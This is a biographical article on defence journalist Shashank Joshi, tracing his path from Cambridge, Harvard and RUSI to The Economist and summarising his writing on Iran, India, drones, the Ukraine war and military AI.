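# Shashank Joshi: his career from RUSI to The Economist and his work on military technology and AI

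## Education, posts and affiliations

Shashank Joshi is a British-educated defence analyst and journalist who heads the Washington bureau of *The Economist*, a London weekly. Roush (2026) reported the appointment on 23 April 2026 in *Joshi named Washington bureau chief for The Economist*. Joshi had previously been the paper's defence editor for nearly eight years, overseeing its coverage of wars, armed forces, nuclear weapons and intelligence. He came to journalism from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), an independent defence and security think-tank in London.

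People who follow debates about AI mostly know Joshi for his work as The Economist's defence editor. He covered the war in Ukraine while both armies were deploying large numbers of drones at the front and starting to add AI. In 2025 the French defence ministry invited him to Paris to give a keynote speech on AI and war.

Several military terms come up often in this work. A drone is an aircraft or other vehicle with no crew on board, flown remotely by a pilot or steered by software. Some drones return to base and others explode on their targets. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with little or no human involvement, though governments and the Red Cross disagree about the exact threshold. Most drones in Ukraine have had a human pilot, so the two terms are not interchangeable. ISR (intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance) means finding out what is on the battlefield. Command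 and control means deciding what forces should do and directing them to do it. Armies use AI for ISR and for command and control as well as in weapons, and much of the debate about military AI is not about autonomous weapons.

Joshi's job in Washington is broader and less military than his old one as defence editor. The National Press Foundation's biography of Idrees Kahloon, who has also held the Washington job, describes it as leading coverage of the White House, Congress and national politics. Many organisations that have hosted Joshi still give his old title. Aspen Security Forum's *Shashank Joshi*, for instance, lists him as defence editor.

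### Cambridge and Harvard

Joshi studied at Gonville and Caius College, Cambridge. He read economics and then social and political sciences, according to King's College London, where he holds a visiting post. He graduated with a starred first, a first-class degree with special distinction.

He then went to Harvard on a Kennedy Scholarship, which pays for British students to study in the United States. He studied in the Department of Government, Harvard's political science department. *Shashank Joshi*, a biography published in about 2017 by the Indian think-tank ORF, dates the scholarship to 2007–08.

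In 2012 Joshi was a doctoral student in international relations at Harvard, according to RUSI's announcement of his study of Iran's nuclear programme, *The Permanent Crisis*. An early Fair Observer profile also describes him as a PhD candidate, and he was still using that description in 2015. Later biographies list degrees from Cambridge and Harvard but no doctorate. The most specific, a University of Oxford event notice, lists a BA from Cambridge and an MA from Harvard.

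He taught at both universities, as a supervisor and as a teaching fellow. He also attended the Summer Workshop on the Analysis of Military Operations and Strategy at Cornell University, a short course that Oxford lists under both Columbia and Cornell. Early in his career, he worked in Moscow on electoral analysis and democratic training for the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that supports elections and political parties abroad, and in New York in regulatory reporting at Citigroup.

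### From think-tanks to The Economist

Joshi began at RUSI in its Asia Programme, working on India and global security. He was an associate fellow, then a research fellow by 2012, and later a senior research fellow. He specialised in the international security of South Asia and the Middle East, and wrote books on Iran's nuclear programme and India's armed forces.

*Shashank Joshi*, a biography last updated in April 2025 by the Estonian defence think-tank ICDS, gives the clearest dates for his posts from 2014 onwards. The table also includes the dates of his scholarship, Australian fellowship and Washington appointment.

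| Years | Post |
| --- | --- |
| 2007–08 | Kennedy Scholar, Harvard University |
| Before 2014 | Associate fellow, then research fellow, RUSI |
| 2014–18 | Senior research fellow, RUSI |
| 2014–16 | Research associate, Changing Character of War Programme, Oxford |
| 2017–18 | Senior policy fellow, Tony Blair Institute for Global Change |
| 2018–26 | Defence editor, *The Economist* |
| 2024 | Distinguished International Fellow, Lowy Institute |
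| From 2026 | Washington bureau chief, *The Economist* |

Joshi held his Oxford and RUSI posts at the same time, and ORF lists his posts at RUSI and the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's policy organisation, together as current jobs. ORF and the Martens Centre's *Shashank Joshi*, both written while he was at the institute, give his title there as senior policy fellow at Renewing the Centre, one of its divisions. That is probably the accurate title, which ICDS shortens to senior fellow.

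He moved to *The Economist* in 2018. He ran its defence coverage, wrote a weekly newsletter, hosted a video podcast and produced special reports on military technology, espionage and the lessons of Ukraine. He also kept up more academic and think-tank connections than is usual for a working journalist.

His closest affiliation is with RUSI. He sat on its advisory board after leaving the staff, and ICDS still listed him as a member in April 2025. The advisory board title also appears in RUSI's *Panel* (2013), beside a recording of him discussing Iran with the broadcaster Jon Snow and the politician David Miliband, but he was a research fellow at the time, so RUSI must have added the title later. RUSI's *Shashank Joshi*, its current biography of him and the fullest available, now lists him as a distinguished fellow. King's College London has also made him a senior visiting fellow in its war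 studies department.

RUSI lists Joshi as the 2024 Distinguished International Fellow of the Lowy Institute, a think-tank in Sydney, with time in Sydney and Canberra, but Lowy's own list of fellows has no entry for that year. Lowy Institute's *Distinguished International Fellowship* describes a scheme, begun in 2013, that brings one prominent figure on international policy to Australia for meetings, speeches and interviews. Past fellows include Jake Sullivan, later the US national security adviser, and Shivshankar Menon, who had held the equivalent job in India. The institute did host Joshi as defence editor. In Lowy Institute's *In conversation with Shashank Joshi*, Sam Roggeveen, who directs its international security programme, questioned him about Ukraine, the Middle East, China's nuclear ambitions, the South China Sea and the American presidential election. Those topics fit 2024, and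 the gap in the list looks more like an oversight than a contradiction.

Joshi also lectures regularly at the UK Defence Academy, including on its Higher Command and Staff Course for senior officers, and has spoken at the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which builds Britain's nuclear warheads.

### Evidence to Parliament

The House of Commons defence and foreign affairs committees have both called Joshi as a witness, several times before he became a journalist, according to ORF. He has also appeared before the House of Lords. Parliament publishes transcripts of these sessions, which are useful because they record what he said under his own name, while *The Economist* prints most of its articles without a byline.

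The House of Lords International Relations and Defence Committee's *Implications of the war in Ukraine for UK defence* (2024) records a session of about an hour on 28 February 2024, the first of a short inquiry. Joshi told the peers that he covered defence, intelligence and "all the other nasty things going on in the world". He agreed on nearly everything with the other witness, Malcolm Chalmers, RUSI's deputy director-general. Their agreement carries slightly less weight than it would between strangers because Joshi had long been attached to RUSI.

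The chair began with the threat from Russia. Joshi described an insular leadership whose intelligence agencies had told it what it wanted to hear, and he urged the committee to treat senior officials' paranoia as sincere. He said Russia was temporarily weaker but was spending 6% of its GDP on defence, and its army was gaining experience of drones and high-intensity fighting that Western armies lacked. He also warned against mocking Russia's reliance on Iran and North Korea, because those suppliers gave it strategic depth. He expected Russia's conventional weakness to make it rely more on nuclear weapons in the short term.

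Lord Robertson, a former NATO secretary-general, asked what this meant for nuclear deterrence in Europe. Joshi added to Chalmers's answer that France can launch a limited nuclear strike from aircraft without revealing where its submarines are. Britain can launch only from submarines, and firing even one missile might reveal a submarine's position. He thought that if the American guarantee weakened, Europeans would have to ask whether they had the right kinds of nuclear weapons as well as enough of them.

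Baroness Coussins suggested that cyberwarfare had hardly mattered in Ukraine. Joshi disagreed, saying that Russian attacks had been frequent and large but had achieved little because Ukraine, with help from Western agencies and companies such as Microsoft and Google, had defended itself so well. On undersea cables, he said that investigators often could not establish who had caused an incident, even months later. He suspected that agents of Ukraine had probably blown up the Nord Stream gas pipelines, but warned clearly that this was uncertain.

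Several peers asked what Britain should buy. Joshi called larger ammunition stocks imperative and wanted allies to buy them jointly, to common standards. He accepted that governments could be accused of waste, since the shells might sit unused for years. On the size of the army, he said that if Britain wants a heavy division that can meet its NATO commitments, it is hard to see the present army providing one in a reasonable time. He reported that NATO's defence planners thought members would need to spend roughly 3% of GDP to carry out the alliance's plans in full, which he called a very tall order politically.

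The exchanges about technology are the most relevant to his later work. Lord Grocott remarked that Ukraine looked like an early 20th-century war, although a Lords committee had recently spent its time on AI and autonomous weapons. Joshi replied that in the 1990s many strategists believed sensors, satellites, computer networks and precision weapons would make wars short and decisive. Those tools had since become cheap enough for the smallest units, he said, but the result was a static war of attrition. He explained that technology makes a stock of shells go further but does not remove the need for a large one. When both sides can see and hit each other, neither breaks through, and a small, expensive force is worn down.

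Lord Alderdice, who ran Oxford's centre on the changing character of war, asked Joshi how far drones had transformed the fighting. Joshi's old programme at Oxford had covered the same subject as the centre. He said drones had transformed the fighting, mainly by finding targets for artillery. A unit with its own drones could strike a target within minutes of spotting it, while a unit without them might need hours. He said limits of range, payload and weather would keep first-person-view drones, which are small racing drones that carry explosives and that pilots often fly through goggles, from replacing artillery completely. But they gave low-level units a new way to attack tanks.

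Joshi feared that the government would "buy more shiny drones" and neglect what they need to work, including skilled operators, relay aircraft to carry the signal over the horizon, and intelligence about where the enemy's jammers are. In the first weeks of the invasion, the Ukrainians had stored up footage of strikes by Turkish TB2 drones and released it gradually, which made the aircraft look more devastating than they were. By 2024, those large drones could barely fly because of jamming and air defences. Chalmers went further, arguing that the models in use would be obsolete within six months and that drones were not making war cheaper once armies counted the people and the constant redesign.

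Joshi's best example of why low cost still mattered was the Shahed, an Iranian attack drone that Russia had also begun to produce. He had handled the wreckage of one and found it crude, but it could carry tens of kilograms of explosive 1,200 kilometres. He had once asked an American official what NATO had with a similar range at a similar price, and the official said it had nothing comparable.

Joshi still would not recommend replacing expensive weapons with cheap ones, which Lord Bruce had suggested as a way round slow British procurement. British and French cruise missiles had destroyed air defences in Crimea and damaged Russia's Black Sea fleet, and a Shahed drone could not have got through to do the same. "It is about hedging; it is not about switching," he told the committee. Defence planners call a combination of a few costly weapons and many simple ones a high-low mix, and Joshi asked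 whether Britain had the balance right.

AI hardly came up, even with Lord Grocott's prompt. Joshi mentioned it once among the technologies at the front, and in effect returned to it when Lord Houghton, a former chief of the defence staff, asked how to keep Ukraine in the fight. Joshi doubted that F-16 fighters or any other "wonder weapons" would turn the war. He said Ukraine needed soldiers, whom it would have to mobilise itself, as well as ammunition, training for large formations, and technology, including naval drones and software that could help a drone find its target over the last hundred metres.

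## Research at RUSI: Iran, India and the spread of drones

At RUSI, Joshi worked mainly on regional subjects, but he also wrote about armed drones, fourteen years before he told the Lords committee his worries about buying more of them. Both of his books appeared in RUSI's Whitehall Papers, a series of short monographs for policymakers, and the technology they discuss is mostly enrichment plants, aircraft carriers and refuelling tankers.

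### Iran's nuclear programme

*The Permanent Crisis* came out in December 2012, when sanctions on Iran were tightening and many people feared an Israeli strike. Joshi's central argument was that the West had a few months to open talks before Iran's presidential election of June 2013 dominated Iranian politics. Otherwise, Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium would keep growing while nobody in Tehran could negotiate.

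According to RUSI's announcement of the book, he wanted an interim deal in which Iran would cap its enrichment and its stockpile, and limit its work at Fordow, an underground enrichment plant. In return, the West would lift some sanctions.

He feared that without a deal the sanctions would become permanent and counterproductive. Sanctions are meant to make a government vulnerable enough to bargain, but Joshi argued that this aim can become almost impossible to distinguish from regime change, and a government that expects its enemies to topple it has more reason to want a bomb. It might then race to build one, or threaten to, even though other countries would almost certainly notice. The resulting war would only delay the programme and drive it further underground. Iran and six world powers did agree an interim deal along broadly similar lines in November 2013, though after the election rather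 than before it.

Joshi also asked what would happen if diplomacy failed. According to the publisher, Routledge, he questioned studies that portrayed a nuclear Iran as fanatical, beyond deterrence and certain to set off a wave of proliferation. He still saw risks, because experience in South Asia, the other region he studied, suggested that a country with nuclear weapons may pursue a more aggressive foreign policy.

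Gawdat Bahgat, a professor at the National Defense University in Washington, reviewed the book in May 2013 and called it well researched and well written. He complained that events had already made it out of date, which is true of almost any book about an ongoing negotiation. He also complained that Joshi sometimes took sides, for instance by writing that Iran had cultivated links with terrorist groups and that it could not be compared to Japan. On terrorism, Bahgat mainly objected to the label. His objection about Japan has more substance, since some analysts believed that Iran wanted what Japan has, a civilian nuclear capability that stops short of a weapon.

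Joshi returned to the subject in 2014 with a RUSI report on how Iran's neighbours were responding to the programme.

### How far India could fight from home

India has disputed borders with two nuclear-armed neighbours, Pakistan and China. In *Indian Power Projection*, Joshi (2015) considered India's conventional superiority over Pakistan largely a myth, because India takes a long time to mobilise and keeps small stocks of munitions. He started from the puzzle of why it was nonetheless buying aircraft carriers, landing ships, refuelling tankers and transport aircraft, which suggest an interest in fighting much further away.

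Part of Joshi's explanation was that Indian defence spending had more than doubled in real terms between 1990 and 2014. India's interests had also spread to energy supplies, citizens living abroad and the sea lanes on which China depends. But he allowed for a less flattering explanation too, that armed services like prestigious equipment and, once they have it, have an incentive to find reasons for it. A country with long-range forces may "learn" to fear distant threats that would not otherwise trouble it.

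Joshi thought the Pentagon's definition of power projection was too broad because it would cover nearly any use of force. He used the term for applying national power beyond a country's immediate borders, usually far beyond, where someone might resist. This excluded sanctions and friendly port visits.

He then divided power projection into two kinds, according to what reaches the target. Air-power projection means destroying distant targets with aircraft or missiles launched from land, sea or air. Land-power projection means sending troops, along with the ships and aircraft that carry and supply them. Sea power has no category of its own because aircraft carriers attack with aircraft and amphibious ships deliver soldiers. This let him compare naval and land-based aircraft directly, though he acknowledged that it left little room for blockades. For each operation, he asked how much resistance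 the force would meet, how long it would have to stay and how far it would have to go.

A separate chapter covers what he called enablers: cooperation between the services, command and intelligence systems, special forces, overseas bases and the defence industry. Without these, expensive equipment does not give a country a military capability. India was buying or developing most of them for wars close to home, and any use further afield was incidental.

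Joshi judged that India's air force could send sizeable groups of combat aircraft, with precision bombs and cruise missiles, more than 1,000km from Indian soil. But it had only six tankers to refuel them, and losing one would endanger a disproportionate number of aircraft. Good air defences would shrink India's reach much further. *Indian Power Projection* concludes that this reach was still nascent and small in scale, lacked some key supporting equipment and was useful mainly against much weaker opponents. Joshi expected local threats to go on shaping Indian defence policy, but he thought India would probably use force beyond its land borders again one day.

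The Diplomat's *Book Review* (2016) called the monograph perhaps the most up-to-date compendium on India's hard power and on what Indian policymakers think of it. The reviewer especially valued it because India, unlike China, publishes no defence white paper, so outsiders have to piece its policy together from news reports and officials' remarks. The review is favourable, and Joshi had written for the magazine. It treats the book mainly as an inventory and says little about the method, which is the more original part.

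### "Droning on"

Joshi wrote his first substantial piece on drones, *Droning on*, in early 2010, near the start of his time at RUSI. It responded to the Quadrennial Defense Review, in which the Pentagon sets out its priorities for Congress every four years. Nearly a tenth of the review's pages mentioned unmanned aircraft. The review came out just as reports were spreading that a drone had killed Hakimullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban. Joshi treated the death as uncertain, and Mehsud had in fact survived.

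The figures in the piece date from 2010, when the most important armed drones were large, reusable and mostly American. The Pentagon planned to increase its round-the-clock patrols by Predators and Reapers, its two main armed drones, from 35 to 50 in the 2011 fiscal year and to 65 in 2015. American forces flew drones for 800,000 hours in 2008, 2,300% more than five years earlier. In 2009 the US Air Force trained more drone pilots than pilots for crewed aircraft. More than three dozen states wanted drones, as did armed groups such as Hezbollah.

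Joshi began with the case for drones, starting with their cost. A Predator cost $4.5m and a Reaper $17m, against about $100m for an F-35 fighter. An hour's flying by an Israeli drone cost less than 5% of an hour in a fighter jet. He noted that drones could not fight other aircraft, and that a large surveillance drone such as the Global Hawk needed a ground team of 20 to 30. He overstated the Reaper's advantage in range by comparing its 3,000 miles with 500 for the F-16 fighter. An F-16 can fly roughly 500 miles to a target and still return, so its total range is much longer.

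Drones could also fly for long periods, and a Global Hawk had recently stayed up for 33 hours. Above all, they carried no pilot who could be captured, so commanders could accept more dangerous missions. In Iraq, drones had watched for people planting roadside bombs and scouted ahead of convoys, and Joshi credited them with a noticeable fall in casualties.

Pakistan was harder to judge. The CIA's campaign there was, Joshi wrote, surely "the worst concealed clandestine operation in the world". It might have killed up to half a dozen militant leaders and 250 to 400 less important targets. He cited an estimate that 35–40% of those killed were civilians, or roughly 250 to 320 people since 2006, which was more than the American government had suggested but far fewer than Pakistani sources implied.

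The evidence on public opinion conflicted. Only 9% of Pakistanis nationally supported the strikes, and two counterinsurgency specialists, David Kilcullen and Andrew Exum, wanted them to stop because of the anger they caused. But in a survey of 550 people in the tribal areas, where the missiles were landing, 52% thought the strikes were accurate and 60% thought they were damaging militant groups. Joshi qualified the survey's findings with "if accurate and reliable", and pointed out that they did not refute Kilcullen and Exum's argument, which concerned opinion across the country. He concluded only that the debate needed more nuance.

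He expected the campaign to run into limits. Militants were getting better at hiding and were moving into cities, where Predators could not follow. The United States relied on Pakistan for local intelligence to identify targets and for supply routes into Afghanistan, so it could not ignore Pakistani anger. Missiles also destroy documents and kill people that a raid might have captured, and an agency that can watch and kill from above may neglect its human sources. Joshi returned to human intelligence in his book on India five years later, writing that aerial imagery alone cannot identify some of the most valuable targets.

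His main argument was that armed drones will make it easier for a government that has them to kill people in another country, with or without that country's permission. He wrote that "a threshold is lowered" because drones are easier to use and deny than a squadron of bombers, and less likely to look like an act of war.

The United States had already used cruise missiles and special forces in the same places, but Joshi argued that cruise missiles could hardly do what drones were doing in Pakistan, and that special forces raids had provoked a far fiercer reaction than aircraft had. His other example was Yemen, where a Predator killed an al-Qaeda planner in 2002 in the first drone attack not directly related to an active theatre of war. By January 2010 a senior Democratic senator was calling for drone or air attacks in Yemen, and surveillance drones were already flying over the country.

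The argument is good, but the evidence for it is thin. Pakistan is an awkward example because its army condemned the strikes in public while quietly accepting them and even choosing some of the targets. The campaign also wasn't deniable in the ordinary sense, as Joshi's own joke about it shows. Drones let both governments avoid acknowledging something that everyone knew. Yemen fits the argument better, but in early 2010 the evidence from there consisted of one old strike and some proposals.

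Later research mostly supports the narrow version of his claim. *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation*, a 2016 paper by the political scientists Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, rejected the idea that drones would soon transform warfare. It argued that drones were too vulnerable to air defences to decide wars between states, but that governments would keep using them against terrorists and domestic opponents. That is close to the use that worried Joshi. Lin-Greenberg, who wrote a more recent book on drones in international crises, told Space Daily that drones let states take actions below the threshold of war that they would not otherwise take, because no crew is at risk.

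### "Emerging Drone Nations"

In 2010 Joshi was mainly asking how drones affected American behaviour. In 2013 he turned to other countries in "Emerging Drone Nations", which he wrote for the journal *Survival* with Aaron Stein, an associate fellow at RUSI who worked on the Middle East. Bergen and Rowland (2014), in *World of Drones*, counted 82 countries that owned drones of some kind in December 2013, but could confirm that only the United States, Britain and Israel had used armed ones.

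Other researchers took the article as evidence that catching up would be hard. Mazzella (2017), in *Armed Drone Proliferation and Strange's International Political Economy*, cited it to show that producing armed drones takes a lot of money and technical skill. *The Race for Drones* (2015), from the American think-tank FPRI, cited it alongside the view that America's lead could not be challenged for the foreseeable future, and called that view complacent. The disagreement was smaller than it sounds, since FPRI itself expected the lead to last another decade or more.

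In a podcast soon afterwards, Stein explained that one of the obstacles was bandwidth, according to a summary by Reuter and Syed (2014) in *Drone U Podcast*. Flying military drones around the world takes so much communications capacity that even the Pentagon had to buy some from commercial companies. China, Russia and other newcomers would therefore be more inclined to use their drones close to home, as a low-risk way to coerce their neighbours. Stein wanted clear policies to prevent accidental escalation, and said the United States should prepare for a world in which it had no monopoly on drones. Joshi may not have agreed with all of this, but the worry about low-risk coercion is close to his own argument of 2010.

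Turkey was Stein's most detailed example. In *The Trouble with Turkey's Drones* (2014), he explained that the Turkish Anka would at first rely on a radio link, like those of other emerging drone states. A radio link works only within line of sight and carries much less data than a satellite link. Turkey planned to launch 17 satellites in eight years, but the rest of its armed forces wanted the bandwidth too.

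The bottleneck held Turkey back, but not for long. Tank, Funaiole and colleagues (2025), in *The Geopolitics of Drone Exports*, cite figures that put Turkey first among the world's drone exporters, ahead of China and the United States. Iran, in fourth place, avoided the bottleneck more cheaply by developing one-way attack drones, which it supplied to Russia and to armed groups, according to IISS (2026), a defence think-tank in London. A drone that flies to fixed coordinates and explodes there does not need a satellite link to carry video back to a pilot. High costs were a fair reason to expect few countries to copy the Reaper, but that reasoning did not extend to the simpler weapons that Russia later fired at Ukraine in large numbers.

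### The balance of his research

Joshi's work on drones in this record consists of one short commentary and one co-written article of 26 pages, while his monographs on Iran and India run to about 130 and 141 pages. The author notes for those two books list fourteen shorter works from 2010 to 2015, none with drones in its title. All are about India, Afghanistan or the Middle East, on subjects such as Indian nuclear doctrine and the Arab uprisings.

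His writing for a wider audience had the same focus. He wrote 48 articles for the Lowy Institute, and of the nine it lists from August 2016 to March 2017, eight are about South Asia. AI does not appear in any of these titles either. In "Droning on", he came closest to the subject when he quoted a line from the Pentagon's review praising the growing "precision, persistence, and autonomy" of unmanned systems. He discussed precision and persistence at length but did not discuss autonomy.

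## Defence editor: how technology and AI entered the reporting

AI became a regular subject of *The Economist*'s defence coverage while Joshi ran it, but it is often hard to tell which articles he wrote because the paper doesn't use bylines. The main reason it gives is a belief that what someone writes matters more than who wrote it. It also attributes the practice partly to historical habit. James Wilson, who founded the paper in 1843, wrote almost all of the first few issues himself, and leaving out names made the staff look bigger. Anonymity now lets many writers share one voice. Staff debate the paper's editorials at open weekly meetings, journalists often work on articles together, and editors rework some of them heavily.

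The Economist does name authors in some formats. A special report, a collection of articles on one subject, is almost always written by one person, who is named once, at the start. The Economist also names journalists who appear in its audio and video. Its website explained this in October 2021 without mentioning newsletters, but *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable* (Tani, 2026) groups newsletters with podcasts and video as work that individual Economist journalists visibly write or host.

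Joshi's special reports, newsletter and broadcasts therefore count as signed. Other organisations credit him with more work, though they do not always name the articles. RUSI, for example, says he has written or co-written more than 30 cover stories but does not list them. He oversaw the rest of the defence coverage, which is unsigned, but the opinions in it are the paper's.

### Autonomous weapons and AI in 2019

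The first sign of AI in his journalism is in his speaker biography for the NATO Engages conference. It lists autonomous weapons, military competition in space and the use of AI in warfare as subjects of his 2019 briefings for *The Economist*, but gives no titles. In September of that year the paper published "Battle algorithm", a long unsigned article on AI in warfare. Joshi probably wrote it or had a large part in it. It doesn't perfectly match the biography's description, because it ran in the science and technology section and the paper has a separate section called Briefing.

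*Battle algorithm* (Jenkins, 2019) summarised the article in Spanish for a Mexican university. It drew on the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who compared AI to the combustion engine because both have many uses. He divided its military uses into letting machines act without supervision, interpreting large amounts of data, and helping to plan or command operations.

The article's figures show why the Pentagon was interested in the second use. In 2011 American drones recorded 327,000 hours (about 37 years) of video. In 2017 the Pentagon set up Project Maven, which used deep learning to pick out objects and suspicious activity in such footage. An American planning program called CADET could do in two minutes what took people about 16 person-hours. The Pentagon's 2020 budget included nearly $1bn for AI and about four times as much for the uncrewed and autonomous vehicles that depend on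 it.

The article also covered the technology's weaknesses. In one experiment, researchers changed 0.04% of the pixels in a picture of a panda, and the software classified it as a monkey. Deep-learning systems also could not explain their choices, which is a problem for commanders who are legally responsible for those choices. Chinese strategists were more impressed by such systems' ability to invent. According to the article, China's Academy of Military Science held a workshop on AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind to play the board game Go, a month after it beat one of the world's best players.

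An unsigned leader published the same week, *Artificial intelligence and war* (2019), called the race for AI-enabled warfare one of the most alarming and least understood parts of the contest between China and America. It reported an American fear that China's rulers had free access to large amounts of data.

### The special report of July 2023

In July 2023 Joshi published a much longer account of military technology, a special report under his own name. *The future of war*, an Economist email to readers, credits him with all seven chapters and says he reported from command posts in Kyiv, NATO headquarters in Brussels and exercises in the English countryside. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, interviewed him about the report the following month.

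Joshi's *The war in Ukraine shows how technology is changing the battlefield* starts with an idea from the 1970s. Soviet generals saw that America was combining sensors to find targets, long-range precision weapons to hit them, and networks to connect the two. They called this the reconnaissance-strike complex. America's quick victory over Iraq in 1991 seemed to prove that it worked, and American thinkers began to talk of a revolution in military affairs, in which an army could paralyse its enemy by striking command posts and supplies, without having to fight over trenches.

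The war in Ukraine confirmed part of this. *Lessons from Ukraine* (Carmona, 2023), a summary of the chapter, reports that six months into the invasion, Russian units with their own drones could strike a target three to five minutes after spotting it, while units without drones took up to half an hour. Joshi cited a wider gap to the House of Lords the next year. An American soldier told him that drones found about 86% of Ukraine's targets. Starlink satellite terminals and Ukrainian apps such as Kropyva then passed the target's position to nearby artillery.

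Little of the chapter was about AI, although its print headline was "Ypres with AI", after the Belgian town that armies fought over for much of the first world war. Ukraine's drones recorded far more video than their radio links could carry, so engineers were adding rudimentary AI that sent back only the target's type and coordinates, in a few kilobytes. Palantir, an American software company, was using more advanced AI to help Ukraine locate valuable targets.

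Joshi argued that mass still counts. Russia had suffered perhaps 200,000 dead and wounded, four times the Soviet casualties in a decade in Afghanistan. By Ukrainian estimates, Russian guns had fired up to 60,000 shells a day in the summer of 2022. Ukraine's targeting software reduced the number of shells it needed by between 15% and 30%, so a brigade that once needed 1,000 shells would still need at least 700.

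Precision weapons also changed how armies used their troops. Russia had about 350,000 soldiers along a front of 1,200km, or roughly 300 per kilometre, a tenth of the average density on the same ground in the second world war. Soldiers spread out because groups get seen and hit. An attacker has to concentrate troops to break even a thin line, which exposes them to the same danger. This explains the stalemate better than the shell figures do. It also explains why Joshi thought technology could offset an enemy's numbers or add to the effect of one's own, but not replace them.

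*Electronic warfare* (2023), a chapter on what happens when precision fails, opens with Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by GPS. Early in the war, Ukrainian gunners could expect one shot to destroy one target. In March 2023 the shells began falling out of the sky or missing, and weeks went by without a confirmed hit. Gunners who can't rely on guided shells have to go back to firing many ordinary ones, so Russian jamming strengthened Joshi's case for mass.

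Joshi also quoted Edward Stringer, a retired British air marshal, as saying that Western assessments before the war had been at the pessimistic end of the range and that Russian electronic warfare was "eminently beatable". RUSI's *The latest in the battle of jamming with electronic beams* (2023) reproduces the quotation. Stringer's view is hard to reconcile with the Excalibur story unless the advantage keeps shifting between the two sides. The report's last chapter suggests that it does, noting that tactics which work one month fail the next.

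Joshi reported that both armies relied on railways but that Ukraine's supply lines had held up better. In the part of the chapter that Low (2023) reproduces, an analyst credits Ukraine's steel and metal industries, which kept parts and tools in stock and made repairs quickly. Ukraine had also pulled old locomotives out of storage. The analyst thought that probably no European member of NATO could have done the same. About 30 flights a day brought Western aid to Rzeszow in eastern Poland, and it then went by land to depots around Ukraine.

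A further chapter of *Warfare after Ukraine* covered the part that civilians play. According to the contents page, Joshi considers the legal questions that arise when civilian and military activity fuse. The first chapter has a good example. A Ukrainian police officer said that in 2022 his units were intercepting 1,000 conversations a day to locate Russian troops, and sharing what they found in a WhatsApp group. Under the laws of war, civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and it is not obvious when passing on a location crosses that line.

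The remaining chapters covered Russia's adaptation, the war at sea and the lessons for Western armies. For the chapter on lessons, *Best practice* (2023), Joshi watched an exercise on Salisbury Plain in which British paratroopers played a Russian-style force. In the first round, the defenders used high-frequency radio, and the attackers located the radio and wiped them out. In the second, the defenders communicated securely, but a drone saw through their poor camouflage. In the third, they hid well and shot the drone down, but the attackers shelled the drone's last recorded position. By the fifth, the defenders had learned to set up decoy transmitters.

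AI appeared in this chapter as a way to identify and rank targets faster, on a drone or in a headquarters. Joshi thought Western armies were badly organised to use it because they took years to buy equipment. An American general told him that attackers, who once needed to outnumber defenders by three to one, might now need nine to one because their troops would have no time to rest. Joshi concluded, as he told the Lords the next year, that technology on both sides wears down an army too small to absorb losses.

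Readers can confuse Joshi's work with The Economist's unsigned articles. Democracy Digest's *Ukraine's killing fields' three big lessons for democracies* credits the special report with a passage on algorithms that find a general's phone signal or a camouflaged tank, but the passage probably comes from the unsigned cover leader.

### The briefing of June 2024

A year later AI was the main subject. The Economist's *Model major-general* (2024) is an unsigned briefing on AI in war. The description of The Economist's *An officer and a gen AI* (2024), a podcast on the same subject three weeks later, names no correspondent. Horowitz and Keith Dear, a former Royal Air Force officer, appear in both the briefing and "Battle algorithm". That hints at a common author, but any defence journalist might have called them, so the briefing is best treated as The Economist's coverage during Joshi's editorship.

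It opens with a British trial called StormCloud. In late 2021 the Royal Navy asked Microsoft and Amazon Web Services how a commando team in the Caribbean might coordinate better with a frigate's missiles. Within 12 weeks the two companies, working with arms firms including BAE Systems and Anduril, had a system to demonstrate in Somerset. Radios linked marines, drones and other sensors so that they could share what they detected. Small computers strapped to the commandos' vehicles processed some of the data, and distant servers processed the rest. Software then directed the drones, identified objects on the ground and suggested which weapon to use against each target. An officer involved in the trial, and so hardly neutral, said the system was far faster and more reliable than officers in a conventional headquarters.

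The briefing also described much more mundane uses of AI. The RAND Corporation, an American think-tank, estimated that predicting when A-10C warplanes would need maintenance could save the US Air Force $25m a month, although the software did worse with parts that rarely failed. The US Army was using algorithms to predict when Ukrainian howitzers would need new barrels. Another model, which had learned from 140,000 personnel files, helped it score candidates for promotion.

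Joshi's special report had described how jamming defeated GPS-guided shells. Jamming was now also a reason to put AI on drones. Russia and Ukraine were both rushing to develop terminal guidance, software that steers a drone over the last stretch to its target even if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. The chips could cost as little as $100. Smoke, decoys and cluttered ground still confused the software, but it was improving quickly.

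According to the briefing, the hardest arguments concerned software for intelligence and command. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israel's army was using a tool called Lavender to identify thousands of Palestinians as targets, and that officers gave its output only cursory scrutiny before ordering strikes. The army replied that Lavender was simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The briefing said it was probably a decision-support system, which combines data from sources such as phone records and satellite images to suggest targets or actions to a commander. It added that if +972 was right about how officers used Lavender, the fault lay with overly broad rules of engagement and lax operators, not the software.

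This understates the software's role. The same briefing quotes Yossi Sariel, the head of an elite Israeli intelligence unit, who wrote in 2021 that people and machines together could generate "thousands of new targets every day" and that humans were the bottleneck in approving them. An army that produces targets at that rate either needs many more people to check them or ends up with the cursory checks that +972 described. The briefing itself warns elsewhere that a commander who approves suggestions mindlessly has handed moral responsibility to a machine.

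Lawyers and scientists objected to AI weapons for different reasons. Noam Lubell, of the University of Essex, argued that existing systems could not recognise hostile intent or tell a child with a toy gun from a short soldier with a real one, and so could not be used lawfully. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, said that someone could print patterns on lampposts that would make a weapon misidentify them as tanks, a higher-stakes version of the panda problem of 2019.

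Soldiers replied that the critics were too optimistic about the alternative. A former British officer conceded that a drone might not recognise an attempt to surrender, but said that nobody can surrender to an artillery barrage either. Dear argued that if machines made fewer errors than people under pressure, it would be unethical not to delegate to them. Tamir Hayman, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, said that in most of his tests the machine had been far more accurate than the human.

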